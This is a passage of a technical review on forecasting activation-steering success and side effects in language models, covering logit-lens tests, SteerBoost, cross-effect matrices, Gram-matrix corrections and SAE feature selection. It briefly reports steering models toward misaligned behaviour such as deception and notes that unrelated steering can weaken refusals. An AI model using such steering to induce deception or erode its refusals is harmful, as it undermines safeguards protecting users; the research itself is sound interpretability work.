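If the kind of behaviour predicted whether steering would work, a forecaster could make a first guess before building any vector. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviours and had another model score the replies from 0 to 100. They compared steering with telling the model to adopt the behaviour.

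| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The result for public figures fits this conclusion well. The high score for personality traits is harder to interpret, because a model that is agreeable by default would score well on agreeableness without any steering. When they varied the steering strength, stock characters and style cues peaked highest, above personality traits, so the ranking isn't stable even within their own experiments.

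They also found that a larger difference between the positive and negative examples did not predict better steering, with a Spearman correlation of -0.12 across the 50 behaviours. This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, since a difference can be large while the examples vary so much that the two sets still overlap. The result suggests that a forecaster should ignore the raw size of the difference. More training examples helped by allowing stronger steering before quality collapsed.

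For behaviours expressed in a single word, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests a forecast that uses only the unedited model. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the activations of an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, and measures how often the correct answer is the top token. If this figure is below 5% at every layer, the paper advises against steering with a difference of means. If it exceeds 10% at some layer, steering will probably work, and the best layer is usually the one with the highest figure.

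In Gemma-2-2B, the usual choice of a middle layer failed this test for all five kinds of factual question in the paper. For example, steering toward "Paris" at layer 13 had no effect, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in the heart of Paris. A trained probe would not have helped choose the layer, because it was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including the early ones where steering had no effect.

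The score's correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success come partly from concepts that score near zero and don't steer. Among concepts above 10%, the correlation was still at least 0.84 on three models but only about 0.5 on the other two. The concepts also shared a format, with similar prompts and two possible answers. Across the paper's five less uniform question types, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

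Two concepts passed the test and still barely responded. For odd and even numbers, the vector pointed away from the target. When the unembedding matrix was applied to it, "odd" ranked 13,440th among the tokens. For gender, the vector did point toward "she", and the paper attributes the weak response to the word's starting probability of about 0.4, which it says left little room to improve. That explanation is weak because a probability of 0.4 could still more than double, and a logit change has nearly its largest effect on probabilities in that range.

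### Detecting failure in the first few tokens

The largest test of steering on individual prompts is ASTEER, a dataset Fan and colleagues built from 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They steered three models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and probe vectors at 18, which produced 1.42 million replies. A judge model labeled each reply under-steered if it was coherent but lacked the concept, successful if it answered the prompt and showed the concept, and over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently. On a sample of 600 replies, the judge's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

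Fan and colleagues left out cases where the unsteered reply already showed the concept. The table gives the percentage of the remaining attempts that succeeded, averaged over all strengths.

| Model | Vector | All concepts | Format and wording | Tone and structure | Persona and topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 19 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 11 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
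| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 22 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 23 | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 16 | 9 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 18 | 10 | 25 | 22 |

Format was the hardest to control in every row. The researchers deliberately included some near-impossible requests, such as a reply with exactly three bullet points, and it isn't obvious how adding a constant vector could make a model stop at three. The rates are low partly because they include steering strengths that were far too weak or too strong. The range of strengths that worked varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

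Their predictor, SteerBoost, steers the model for the first six tokens of a reply. It then runs the unsteered model on the same prompt and the same six tokens, so that any difference in the activations comes from the vector alone. If $\tilde h$ is the steered activation and $h$ the unsteered one, the main features are

$$\cos(\tilde h, v), \qquad \cos(\tilde h - h,\, v), \qquad \|\tilde h - h\|, \qquad \cos(\tilde h, h)$$

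SteerBoost calculates these at four of the six tokens and at seven layers, from the steered layer to 15 layers above it. It also uses the changes in these features from token to token, the length of the vector and the steering strength. A set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, predicts the label from all these inputs.

Fan and colleagues report the results as macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each of the three labels and averages those scores. A predictor that always gave the same label would score at most 0.33. For difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on new prompts for the 120 concepts in its training data and about 0.70 on 30 new concepts. For probe vectors, it scored 0.68 to 0.74 on new prompts for the training concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on the new concepts.

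SteerBoost correctly predicted 87% to 93% of over-steered replies. Success was the hardest label to predict, and SteerBoost misclassified 20% to 37% of successful replies as under-steered. Someone who raised the steering strength whenever it predicted under-steering would therefore spoil some edits that were already working.

The first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the trees' feature importance, while the layers mattered about equally. The direction of the activation's change was more informative than its size.

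SteerBoost relies on measurements taken early in a steered run, so it does not forecast from the untouched model. Only two of its inputs, the vector's length and the steering strength, are known beforehand. For difference-of-means vectors, a classifier using only these two inputs scored between 0.68 and 0.78 on known concepts, but 0.52 to 0.64 on new ones. It probably did better on known concepts because each concept has its own vector, so the vector's length identifies the concept and therefore which strengths worked before. For new concepts, most of SteerBoost's predictive value comes from measuring the steered run.

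Early detection is still useful for choosing a strength. Fan and colleagues' method, SteerBoost, ranks all the strengths by predicted chance of success, generates full replies for at most the top 20, and stops at the first success. It needed about 40% as many tokens as the fairest baseline, a search that starts at the lowest strength and also stops at its first success. Both methods rely on a judge to recognise success, and the savings may differ for larger models.

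### A procedure before the first steered run

The thresholds below come from a few models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are starting points for other models.

1. **Check that there are enough training pairs.** On most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500, and 150 pairs brought it above 0.95. With very few pairs, the agreement measures mislead: ten unrelated differences of equal length, all at right angles, give a ratio $M$ of only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If random subsets of 100 pairs give clearly different vectors, collect more pairs before going on.

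2. **Calculate $M$ and $d'$ from the training pairs.** Stop if $M$ is above 4 or the positive and negative examples overlap heavily along the vector. Then look for mixed behaviours or formatting effects in the pairs, and rebuild the vector or choose another method. Braun's figures for $M$ come from questions with the answer letter already filled in, so with another format it is better to compare $M$ with that of a behaviour known to steer well.

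3. **If the target is a single word, apply the logit lens at every layer.** Stop if the correct answer comes out on top in fewer than 5% of prompts at every layer. Also multiply the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, and stop if the target word ranks far down the list. For a behaviour such as sycophancy, which no single word expresses, skip this step.

4. **Run the unsteered model on the prompts where the edit will be used.** Leave out prompts on which it already shows the behaviour. If its answers differ greatly from those under the training prompt, build a new vector under the new prompt instead of relying on transfer.

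5. **Calculate the slope $\nabla m \cdot v$ for each remaining prompt.** This is the slope of $m(\alpha)$ at $\alpha = 0$, so it is a first-order forecast of the steerability that Tan and colleagues measured. For longer answers, $m$ can be the difference in log-probability between two prepared replies, one with the behaviour and one without. A negative slope predicts that the vector will push that prompt the wrong way. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun tested this forecast, and its sign is doubtful wherever the reliability score $R$ is close to 1. Don't steer prompts with a clearly negative slope, and stop the whole edit if there are more of them than the application can tolerate.

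6. **If nothing has stopped the edit, steer a few tokens on a sample of prompts.** Compare the steered and unsteered activations as SteerBoost does, and lower the strength where they indicate over-steering. Where they indicate under-steering, read a full reply before raising it.

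## Forecasting which other behaviours steering will change

A vector that reliably produces its target behaviour can still change many others. Ong and colleagues measured these changes by steering three models toward each of 67 behaviours in turn and scoring every reply on all 67. They then tested how much of the result a forecaster could have predicted from the unsteered model.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

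The list covers behaviours from areas such as coding, tutoring, customer support and safety, including giving examples, asking for clarification and writing tests. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer (layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, 22 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B, and 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B). They used 96 prompts of six kinds, because a side effect can only appear on prompts that give the behaviour a chance to occur, as when an angry user gives the model someone to calm down.

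At each of five steering strengths, they generated four replies per prompt, and a judge model scored most behaviours from 1 to 4. This gives 20 scores for each combination of steered behaviour $i$, measured behaviour $j$ and prompt. The slope of a straight line fitted to those scores is the rate at which $j$ changes with the steering strength $\alpha$. The average slope over all the prompts is one entry, $M_{ij}$, of the cross-effect matrix. Row $i$ shows how steering toward $i$ affects each measured behaviour, and column $j$ shows how steering toward each behaviour affects $j$. Multiplying an entry by the width of the usable range of strengths gives the change across that range in points on the judge's scale. For example, a slope of 5 over a range from -0.02 to 0.02 is a change of 0.2 points.

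The researchers analysed a vector's row only if the vector moved its target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They counted an entry as a side effect only if it differed significantly from zero after a correction for the thousands of entries tested.

The measurements repeat fairly well. Matrices built from separate halves of the prompts ranked their entries similarly, with Spearman correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first. The human evidence is weaker. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of scores reached the planned correlation of 0.70 on only four behaviours. The matrix is therefore a good record of what model judges detect, but it is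 less certain that a reader would notice the same changes.

### One pattern behind most of the change

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs were coupled, depending on the model, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering toward clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative. The number of behaviours changed varied a lot between vectors. On the same model, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed 9.

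A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. It amounts to a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, and it has a simple form:

$$M_{ij} \approx s_i\, t_j$$

Here $s_i$ is how much vector $i$ makes the model elaborate, and $t_j$ is how strongly behaviour $j$ responds to elaboration. If $s_i$ is 0.8, a behaviour with $t_j = 0.5$, such as giving examples, rises by 0.40, and one with $t_j = -0.6$, such as keeping answers minimal, falls by 0.48.

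The judge might produce this pattern, for example by giving longer replies higher scores on everything. Ong and colleagues tested for this in several ways. In unsteered replies, the strongest pattern among the same 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. A model of side effects based on reply length explained 11% to 19% of the matrix. Behaviours that almost never occur together might move in opposite directions by definition, but such pairs were no more common among the side effects than among all pairs. Steering therefore seems to cause most of the pattern.

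A forecaster can use this pattern before measuring anything else. If a vector's training texts differ in how much they elaborate, the vector will probably change examples, explanations and suggestions for next steps, whatever behaviour it is named after. But the pattern explains the bulk of the total change better than it explains individual side effects. Between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects came mostly from something else, and at least 80% kept their sign after the researchers subtracted the pattern. Some changes outside the pattern matter for safety, because steering for an unrelated purpose can weaken a model's refusals.

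### Why the similarity of two vectors is not enough

Cosine similarity between steering vectors can't predict the side effects for every pair of behaviours. The usual shortcut is to expect a side effect where the similarity is high, but similarity is the same in both directions and the effects may not be. Steering behaviour A can increase B even though steering B decreases A. This happened in 18% to 26% of pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other (39, 95 and 53 pairs on the three models), including thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure on Gemma-3-4B. When the researchers randomly split the prompts in half, both effects kept their signs in each half for at least 95% of these pairs.

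Suppose that steering toward behaviour 1 raises behaviour 2 by 0.3, and steering toward behaviour 2 lowers behaviour 1 by 0.4. Any similarity measure $f$ with

$$f(v_1, v_2) = f(v_2, v_1)$$

gives one number for both effects. Rescaling that number or fitting a line to it still gives one forecast, so at least one of the two signs must be wrong. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the midpoint, -0.05, which misses both effects by 0.35.

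The elaboration pattern can produce such pairs by itself. If behaviour A has $s = 0.8$ and $t = 0.5$, and behaviour B has $s = -0.4$ and $t = 0.6$, then steering toward A changes B by 0.48, and steering toward B changes A by -0.20. Thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure may work this way, if a model that writes more about its uncertainty writes less about everything else.

Ong and colleagues tested cosine similarity by fitting a line from cosines to measured effects, leaving out one behaviour at a time and predicting its row and column of effects. Plain cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance on the three models, and the best variant on each model explained at most 23%. On the Gemma models, the best variant was whitened cosine, which first rescales the space so that ordinary activations vary about equally in every direction.

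Asymmetry alone doesn't explain scores this low. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, the average of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$, and a remainder. The symmetric part accounted for 59% to 65% of the squared size of these matrices, though counting each behaviour's effect on itself raises that figure. A symmetric measure could therefore, in principle, do much better than 23%. Cosine similarity also does badly because it compares two steering vectors rather than a steering vector with a probe.

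### A forecast from unsteered text

The method that Ong and colleagues propose treats the two behaviours differently. The steered behaviour enters as a steering vector, and the affected behaviour enters as a probe at a later layer. They need only ordinary replies to build it:

1. Generate unsteered replies to the six kinds of prompt (between 1,288 and 2,039 of them, depending on the model) and have the judge score each on all 67 behaviours.
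2. Record the activations at the layer where the steering vector will go in, $h^{\text{in}}$, and at a readout layer four or five layers later, $h^{\text{out}}$.
3. For each behaviour $j$, fit a linear probe $r_j$ that predicts the judge's score from $h^{\text{out}}$. This is possible even for behaviours that no vector can steer.
4. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The fit is a ridge regression, which penalises large entries by an amount $\lambda$:

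$$\min_W \sum \|h^{\text{out}} - W h^{\text{in}}\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

5. For steered behaviour $i$ and affected behaviour $j$, calculate

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j \cdot W v_i$$

The score follows from the earlier steps. Steering changes $h^{\text{in}}$ in proportion to $v_i$, the map turns this into a change proportional to $W v_i$ at the readout layer, and the probe's reading changes by the dot product of that change with the probe's direction. A positive score means that behaviour $j$ is expected to increase. The affected behaviours can be ranked by the size of their scores, but the scores don't give the change in judge points.

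A case with two dimensions shows how the two directions come apart. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.4 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_1 = r_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = r_2 = (0, 1)$$

Then $W v_1 = (1,\ 0.3)$, so steering toward behaviour 1 changes behaviour 2 by $r_2 \cdot W v_1 = +0.3$. Similarly, $W v_2 = (-0.4,\ 1)$, so steering toward behaviour 2 changes behaviour 1 by $r_1 \cdot W v_2 = -0.4$. The cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is zero, which would suggest no side effect either way. Taking the cosine between $W v_1$ and $W v_2$ doesn't help, because it also gives a single value for both effects, about -0.09.

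If $W$ were the identity matrix, the score would be $r_j \cdot v_i$, the dot product of a probe and a steering vector, which measures spillover at the edited layer. $W$ adds an estimate of what the next few layers do. It statistically summarises how the two layers vary together in ordinary text, whereas the slopes in $J$ come from the network's own equations at one activation. $W$ predicted new unsteered activations well on the Gemma models ($R^2$ of 0.88 and 0.92) and less well on Qwen (0.52), but steered activations may not follow the same relation.

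### How well the forecast ranks side effects

Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured effects they had held back. They kept only affected behaviours that the probes could detect reliably in unsteered text, which left 37 to 46 of the 67. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between forecast and measured side effects when the steered behaviour is new.

| Method | What it needs | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
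|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | Steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | Steering vectors, unsteered text | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | Unsteered text | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effect on each behaviour | Measured matrix | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Copy from the most similar vector | Measured matrix | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
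| Real activation change, read by the probes | Steered runs | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Estimated ceiling | Repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

When the affected behaviour was new instead, the probe with the map scored 0.27 to 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.79 to 0.89 set by measurement noise. Across both tests, the scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 and the ceilings from 0.79 to 0.91. For a random pair of affected behaviours, the forecast correctly identified which would change more in the positive direction 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

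These scores are also slightly inflated. The researchers chose the value of the penalty $\lambda$ that gave the best forecasts of the other behaviours' measured side effects, so the version in the table depends on some steering results. With a fixed penalty, the correlations for new steered behaviours were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35. On all 67 affected behaviours, including those that the probes recognise poorly, the tuned version scored 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27. On Gemma-3-4B, its score was below the 0.26 from using each behaviour's average effect as the forecast.

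The forecast was better at predicting signs. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it gave the correct sign for 68%, 78% and 71% on the three models, while always guessing the more common sign was correct for 50% to 58%. This predicted tenth contained only about a fifth of the side effects that were actually in the largest tenth, but the forecast gave the correct sign for at least 90% of those it did contain.

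Plain cosine did almost as well on signs, with 66%, 75% and 67%. Where both methods could make a forecast, the map's advantage was 1 to 4 percentage points and not statistically significant on any model. This fits the finding that a minority of pairs have opposite signs. The probe's clearest practical advantage is that it also covers behaviours without a working steering vector.

### What limits the forecast

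How much a behaviour changes depends more on which behaviour it is than on which steering vector is used. The behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the vector alone explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours respond to almost any steering, and ranking behaviours by their average change identifies large effects better than the forecast does. Of the five behaviours ranked most likely to change, 42% to 54% were correct using the averages and 25% to 34% using the forecast.

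Such a list needs a measured matrix. Where one exists, copying from the most similar vector is a good starting point. Adding the forecast to it improved the result in all six tests, for example from 0.52 to 0.55 for new vectors on Gemma-3-12B. For a new model, it seems reasonable to list initiative, example giving and other signs of elaboration, since that pattern appeared in all three models.

Better probes would improve these forecasts more than a better map would. Giving the probes the real activation change from a steered run removes any error in $W$, but the correlation rose only on Gemma-3-12B, from 0.39 to 0.45, and fell slightly on the other two models. When Ong and colleagues instead fitted new readout vectors to measured side effects, which requires steering data, the correlation for new steered behaviours rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain much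 of the missing information, but probes trained on ordinary text don't extract it, perhaps because steering takes the activations outside the range that such text produces.

The length of $W v$ is useful for choosing between vectors. Ranking vectors by this length predicted their ranking by total side effects, with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers used weaker steering for vectors that damaged the text sooner. After they adjusted for steering strength, the correlations were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer statistically significant.

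### Correcting for overlap between vectors

If an editor forecasts that a vector will disturb another behaviour, they can try to change the vector. The simplest correction deals with overlap between steering vectors, which also matters when someone adds several at once. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered answers to questions about climate change toward four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to the future. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines between the four vectors ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, apparently because each vector also made the model more opinionated in general.

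Put the unit vectors $d_1, \dots, d_K$ in the columns of a matrix $D$, and let $w$ list how much of each value the editor wants. Adding $Dw$ to the activation moves it along the value directions by

$$D^\top D\, w = G w$$

where $G$, the Gram matrix, contains the cosines between the vectors. Pan and colleagues use the coefficients $G^{-1}w$ instead, which gives

$$D^\top D\, G^{-1} w = w$$

so that the activation moves along each direction by exactly the requested amount. With two vectors whose cosine is 0.8 and a request for the first value only, $w = (1, 0)$ and the coefficients become 2.78 and -2.22. The edit subtracts a large part of the second vector to cancel the overlap. It is also 1.67 times as long as before, so if the editor keeps the length fixed, the push along the first direction falls to 0.6 of what it was.

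A judge model compared steered with unsteered replies and chose the one that emphasised a given value more, so a 50% win rate means no difference. The net steering effect is the steered replies' win rate on the target value minus their average win rate on the other three. The correction raised this effect from 5.9% to 14.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Gains were smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, at most 4.4 percentage points for any kind of vector, and in Qwen2.5-7B, where the effect rose from 2.5% to 7.2%. An instruction in the prompt did about as well as corrected steering, scoring 16.9% in Llama-3.2-3B, and combining the two gave 27.7%.

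The separate win rates put the 14.0% in a different light. Emphasis on the target rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%, while the rate for the other values fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. Before the correction, the other values had on average hardly changed, although the cosines implied that they should rise by more than half as much as the target. After it, the model emphasised them less than it would have without steering. That may be what an editor wants when values compete for space in an answer, but by the definition of a side effect used here, the correction added one. (In a smaller test on 20 questions, the uncorrected rate for the other values was 63% to 65%, closer to what the cosines implied.)

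The correction also can't add a signal that a vector lacks. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering toward duties to the future raised the other values more than the target, and the correction widened the gap. When the request was to raise two values at once and their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.76, the corrected replies matched the request less well than the uncorrected ones, probably because the correction pushes similar vectors apart.

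### Vectors at right angles that still interfere

The guarantee for $G^{-1}$ covers the edited layer but not later ones. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested how much this limitation matters. They adjusted vectors for the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-8B so that every pair was at right angles, with cosines below $10^{-8}$. They then steered the models toward and away from each trait during a personality questionnaire, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

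In Llama-3-8B, the adjusted openness vector changed the traits by these amounts, taking the score when steered toward openness minus the score when steered away from it:

| Trait | Change |
|---|---|
| Openness (the target) | +2.90 |
| Conscientiousness | +1.90 |
| Extraversion | +3.00 |
| Agreeableness | +2.70 |
| Neuroticism | -3.00 |

Two side effects were larger than the intended effect. Before the adjustment, openness had changed by 3.1 and neuroticism by -3.5, so removing all the overlap made little difference. The replies were also less fluent than those in the group's earlier work with unadjusted vectors.

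The exact sizes warrant some caution. The largest possible change on this scale is 4, so the steering was strong enough to push several traits close to their limits, and gentler steering might be more selective. By Bhandari and colleagues' measure, the adjusted vectors also kept 83% to 94% of the original signal, so it is not very surprising that they produced similar behaviour. Even so, giving the vectors a cosine of zero clearly didn't make the traits independent.

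Other researchers are more optimistic about geometry. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, also make their vectors orthogonal so that several traits can be steered at once. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering toward nervousness changed carelessness less than nervousness, despite a cosine of 0.60 between the two vectors, and concludes that steering stays targeted. Carelessness still changed, however, and the cosine would not have been a good forecast either here or in the openness example, where it was zero and the side effects were as large as the target effect. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts one vector for the whole combination of traits instead of adding separate vectors.

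The two-dimensional example shows why right angles are not enough. There $v_1$ and $v_2$ are already perpendicular, so $G$ is the identity matrix and $G^{-1}$ changes nothing, but the side effects of +0.3 and -0.4 remain. To raise behaviour 1 alone, the editor would have to cancel the mixing in $W$:

$$W^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.89\\-0.27\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding 0.89 of $v_1$ and subtracting 0.27 of $v_2$ changes behaviour 1 by 1 and behaviour 2 by 0. On a real model, every error in $W$ and the probes would affect this correction. Pan and colleagues tried something similar with measured responses to small amounts of steering, but the estimates were unusable because the effects were tiny and their standard deviation across questions was about twelve times their average. The responses were close to linear only when the edit was below 1% of the activation's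 length, while useful steering needed about 15%.

### Counting the cost to behaviours nobody listed

All these corrections protect only behaviours for which the editor has a vector or a probe. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, instead estimate the total disturbance to everything else. If steering moves an activation from $h$ to $x$, the reading along any feature direction $f$ changes by $f \cdot (x - h)$. Squaring this and averaging over features gives a damage score. Since nobody has a full list of features, they substitute the model's activations on ordinary text:

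$$\text{damage} = (x-h)^\top \Sigma\, (x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{ref}}\, h_{\text{ref}}^\top\big]$$

where $h_{\text{ref}}$ is an activation from that text. The score is high when the edit moves along directions that ordinary activations use heavily. If the average squared activation is 4 along one axis and 1 along another, a shift of 0.1 scores 0.04 along the first and 0.01 along the second. A forecaster can calculate it for any planned edit from unedited runs, though the result doesn't identify which behaviours will change or in which direction.

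In Qwen2.5-14B, the damage score had a correlation below -0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers varied the steering strength, and both damage and errors grow with strength. The length of the edit alone might have correlated with accuracy just as well.

Their steering method, COAST, is a better test of the weighting. It keeps the activation's length fixed, sets how closely the result must align with the target direction, and searches for the activation that does the least damage. If changes in every direction did equal damage, the answer would be a plain rotation toward the target. Compared with that rotation, COAST changed average benchmark accuracy by between -0.25 and +0.33 percentage points across four models. Knowing which directions ordinary text uses most therefore did little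 to protect the models' other abilities once the edit preserved the activation's length.

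## Choosing a sparse autoencoder feature that will steer cleanly

Instead of correcting a vector that disturbs other behaviours, an editor can pick a different one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers thousands. It is a small network, trained on one layer's activations, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$a_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad h \approx c + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

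Here $a_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ fires, $e_i$ is its encoder direction and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero, and $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants. To steer with feature $f$, the editor adds $\alpha d_f$ to the residual stream.

Trying every feature takes a lot of compute. A common dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features, so testing each at eight strengths on 100 prompts would mean generating about 13 million replies.

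### Features that detect and features that act

People usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that make it fire. Those texts show what its encoder direction detects, but steering uses its decoder direction. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) therefore distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which make a recognisable set of tokens more likely.

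To tell them apart, they apply the logit lens to the decoder direction and list its top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest-firing tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If its rank is $r$ and its probability $p$, in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they calculate

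$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

and subtract the value of $P$ without the amplification.

One layer-8 feature that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a layer-22 feature for "hair", which has an output score of 0.81, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. In the two Gemma-2 models tested, high input scores were typical in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few features had high scores on both.

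Dropping features with an output score below 0.1 raised the AxBench steering score, which has a maximum of 2, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against the benchmark's published results, which were lower than their own unfiltered results.

The output score requires a steered run, so it is a quick measurement rather than a forecast. The equivalent forecast is the direct-logit footprint, $W d_f$, where $W$ is the unembedding matrix. It gives the change in every logit if the later layers passed the edit on unaltered. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to find features for reasoning strategies such as backtracking. They computed the footprints of 65,536 features with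 one matrix product and kept the few dozen whose top ten tokens included strategy keywords. They then steered with each of these on 50 problems and selected the best. On new competition problems, judges found the strategy more evident with steering in 76% of cases, compared with 62% for an ordinary steering vector. The dictionary came from the last layer, where the footprint leaves out only the final normalisation, but the footprint is less reliable at earlier layers.

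A clear description of a feature is a poor substitute for either score. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and found only a weak correlation between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered (Kendall rank correlation of 0.30). The correlation disappeared among the features that steered best. The researchers selected those features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its top tokens. This method improved steering scores by 53% on average over selection by output score. But for each SAE they tried several subsets and kept the one that steered best, which may explain part of the gain.

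### Stability and spread

A feature that promotes the right words can still have side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether a feature's properties can predict them. The study took 300 features from existing dictionaries for each of four models and added each feature's decoder direction, at strength 1, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Each feature fired strongly on some passages and hardly at all on others.

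The first measure is stability across contexts. If $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the logits on passage $i$ and $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\!\left(\Delta z_i,\ \overline{\Delta z}\right)\right|$$

A value of 1 means the change always lies along the same line. Because the measure uses the absolute value, a feature can count as stable even if its effect reverses on some passages, so Duan also reports a signed version.

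The second measure, spread to other features, is the number of features in a later layer's dictionary whose activations change by more than 0.05, divided by the length of the logit change vector. A feature that changes 14 others by more than that threshold and changes the logits by a length of 4 has a spread of 3.5. Without the division, features with strong effects would look worse simply because they change more.

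Duan calculated four groups of predictors before steering:

- Geometry: the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, the cosine between them, and decoder crowding, the average absolute cosine between $d_f$ and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.
- Firing patterns: how often the feature fires and how evenly its activity is distributed over texts.
- Co-firing: how many other features fire at the same time.
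- Direct-logit footprint: the length of $W d_f$ and how far it concentrates on a few tokens.

Crowding matters because a direction that overlaps with many others is likely to disturb more of them.

A ridge regression combined all the predictors except how strongly the feature fires. The table gives its Spearman correlations on held-out features, and its average gain over two simple baselines across eight measures of the steering effect.

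| Model | Signed stability | Number of features moved | Gain over firing frequency | Gain over firing strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The gains are large partly because the baselines are weak. Firing frequency had almost no correlation with the number of features moved in any model. The Llama figure of 0.63 is also inflated, because decoder directions in that dictionary differ in length, and a longer direction makes a larger edit at the same $\alpha$. The correlation for spread, which corrects for effect size, was 0.47, still well above the baselines' 0.16 and 0.23.

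### Screening features on fresh contexts

To test whether the forecasts help in choosing better features, Duan fitted the regression on some features, ranked the rest by predicted cleanliness (high stability and low spread), and steered on new passages with 25 to 32 features from each end of the ranking.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Spread, predicted clean | Spread, predicted messy | Significant difference |
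|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 | Stability |
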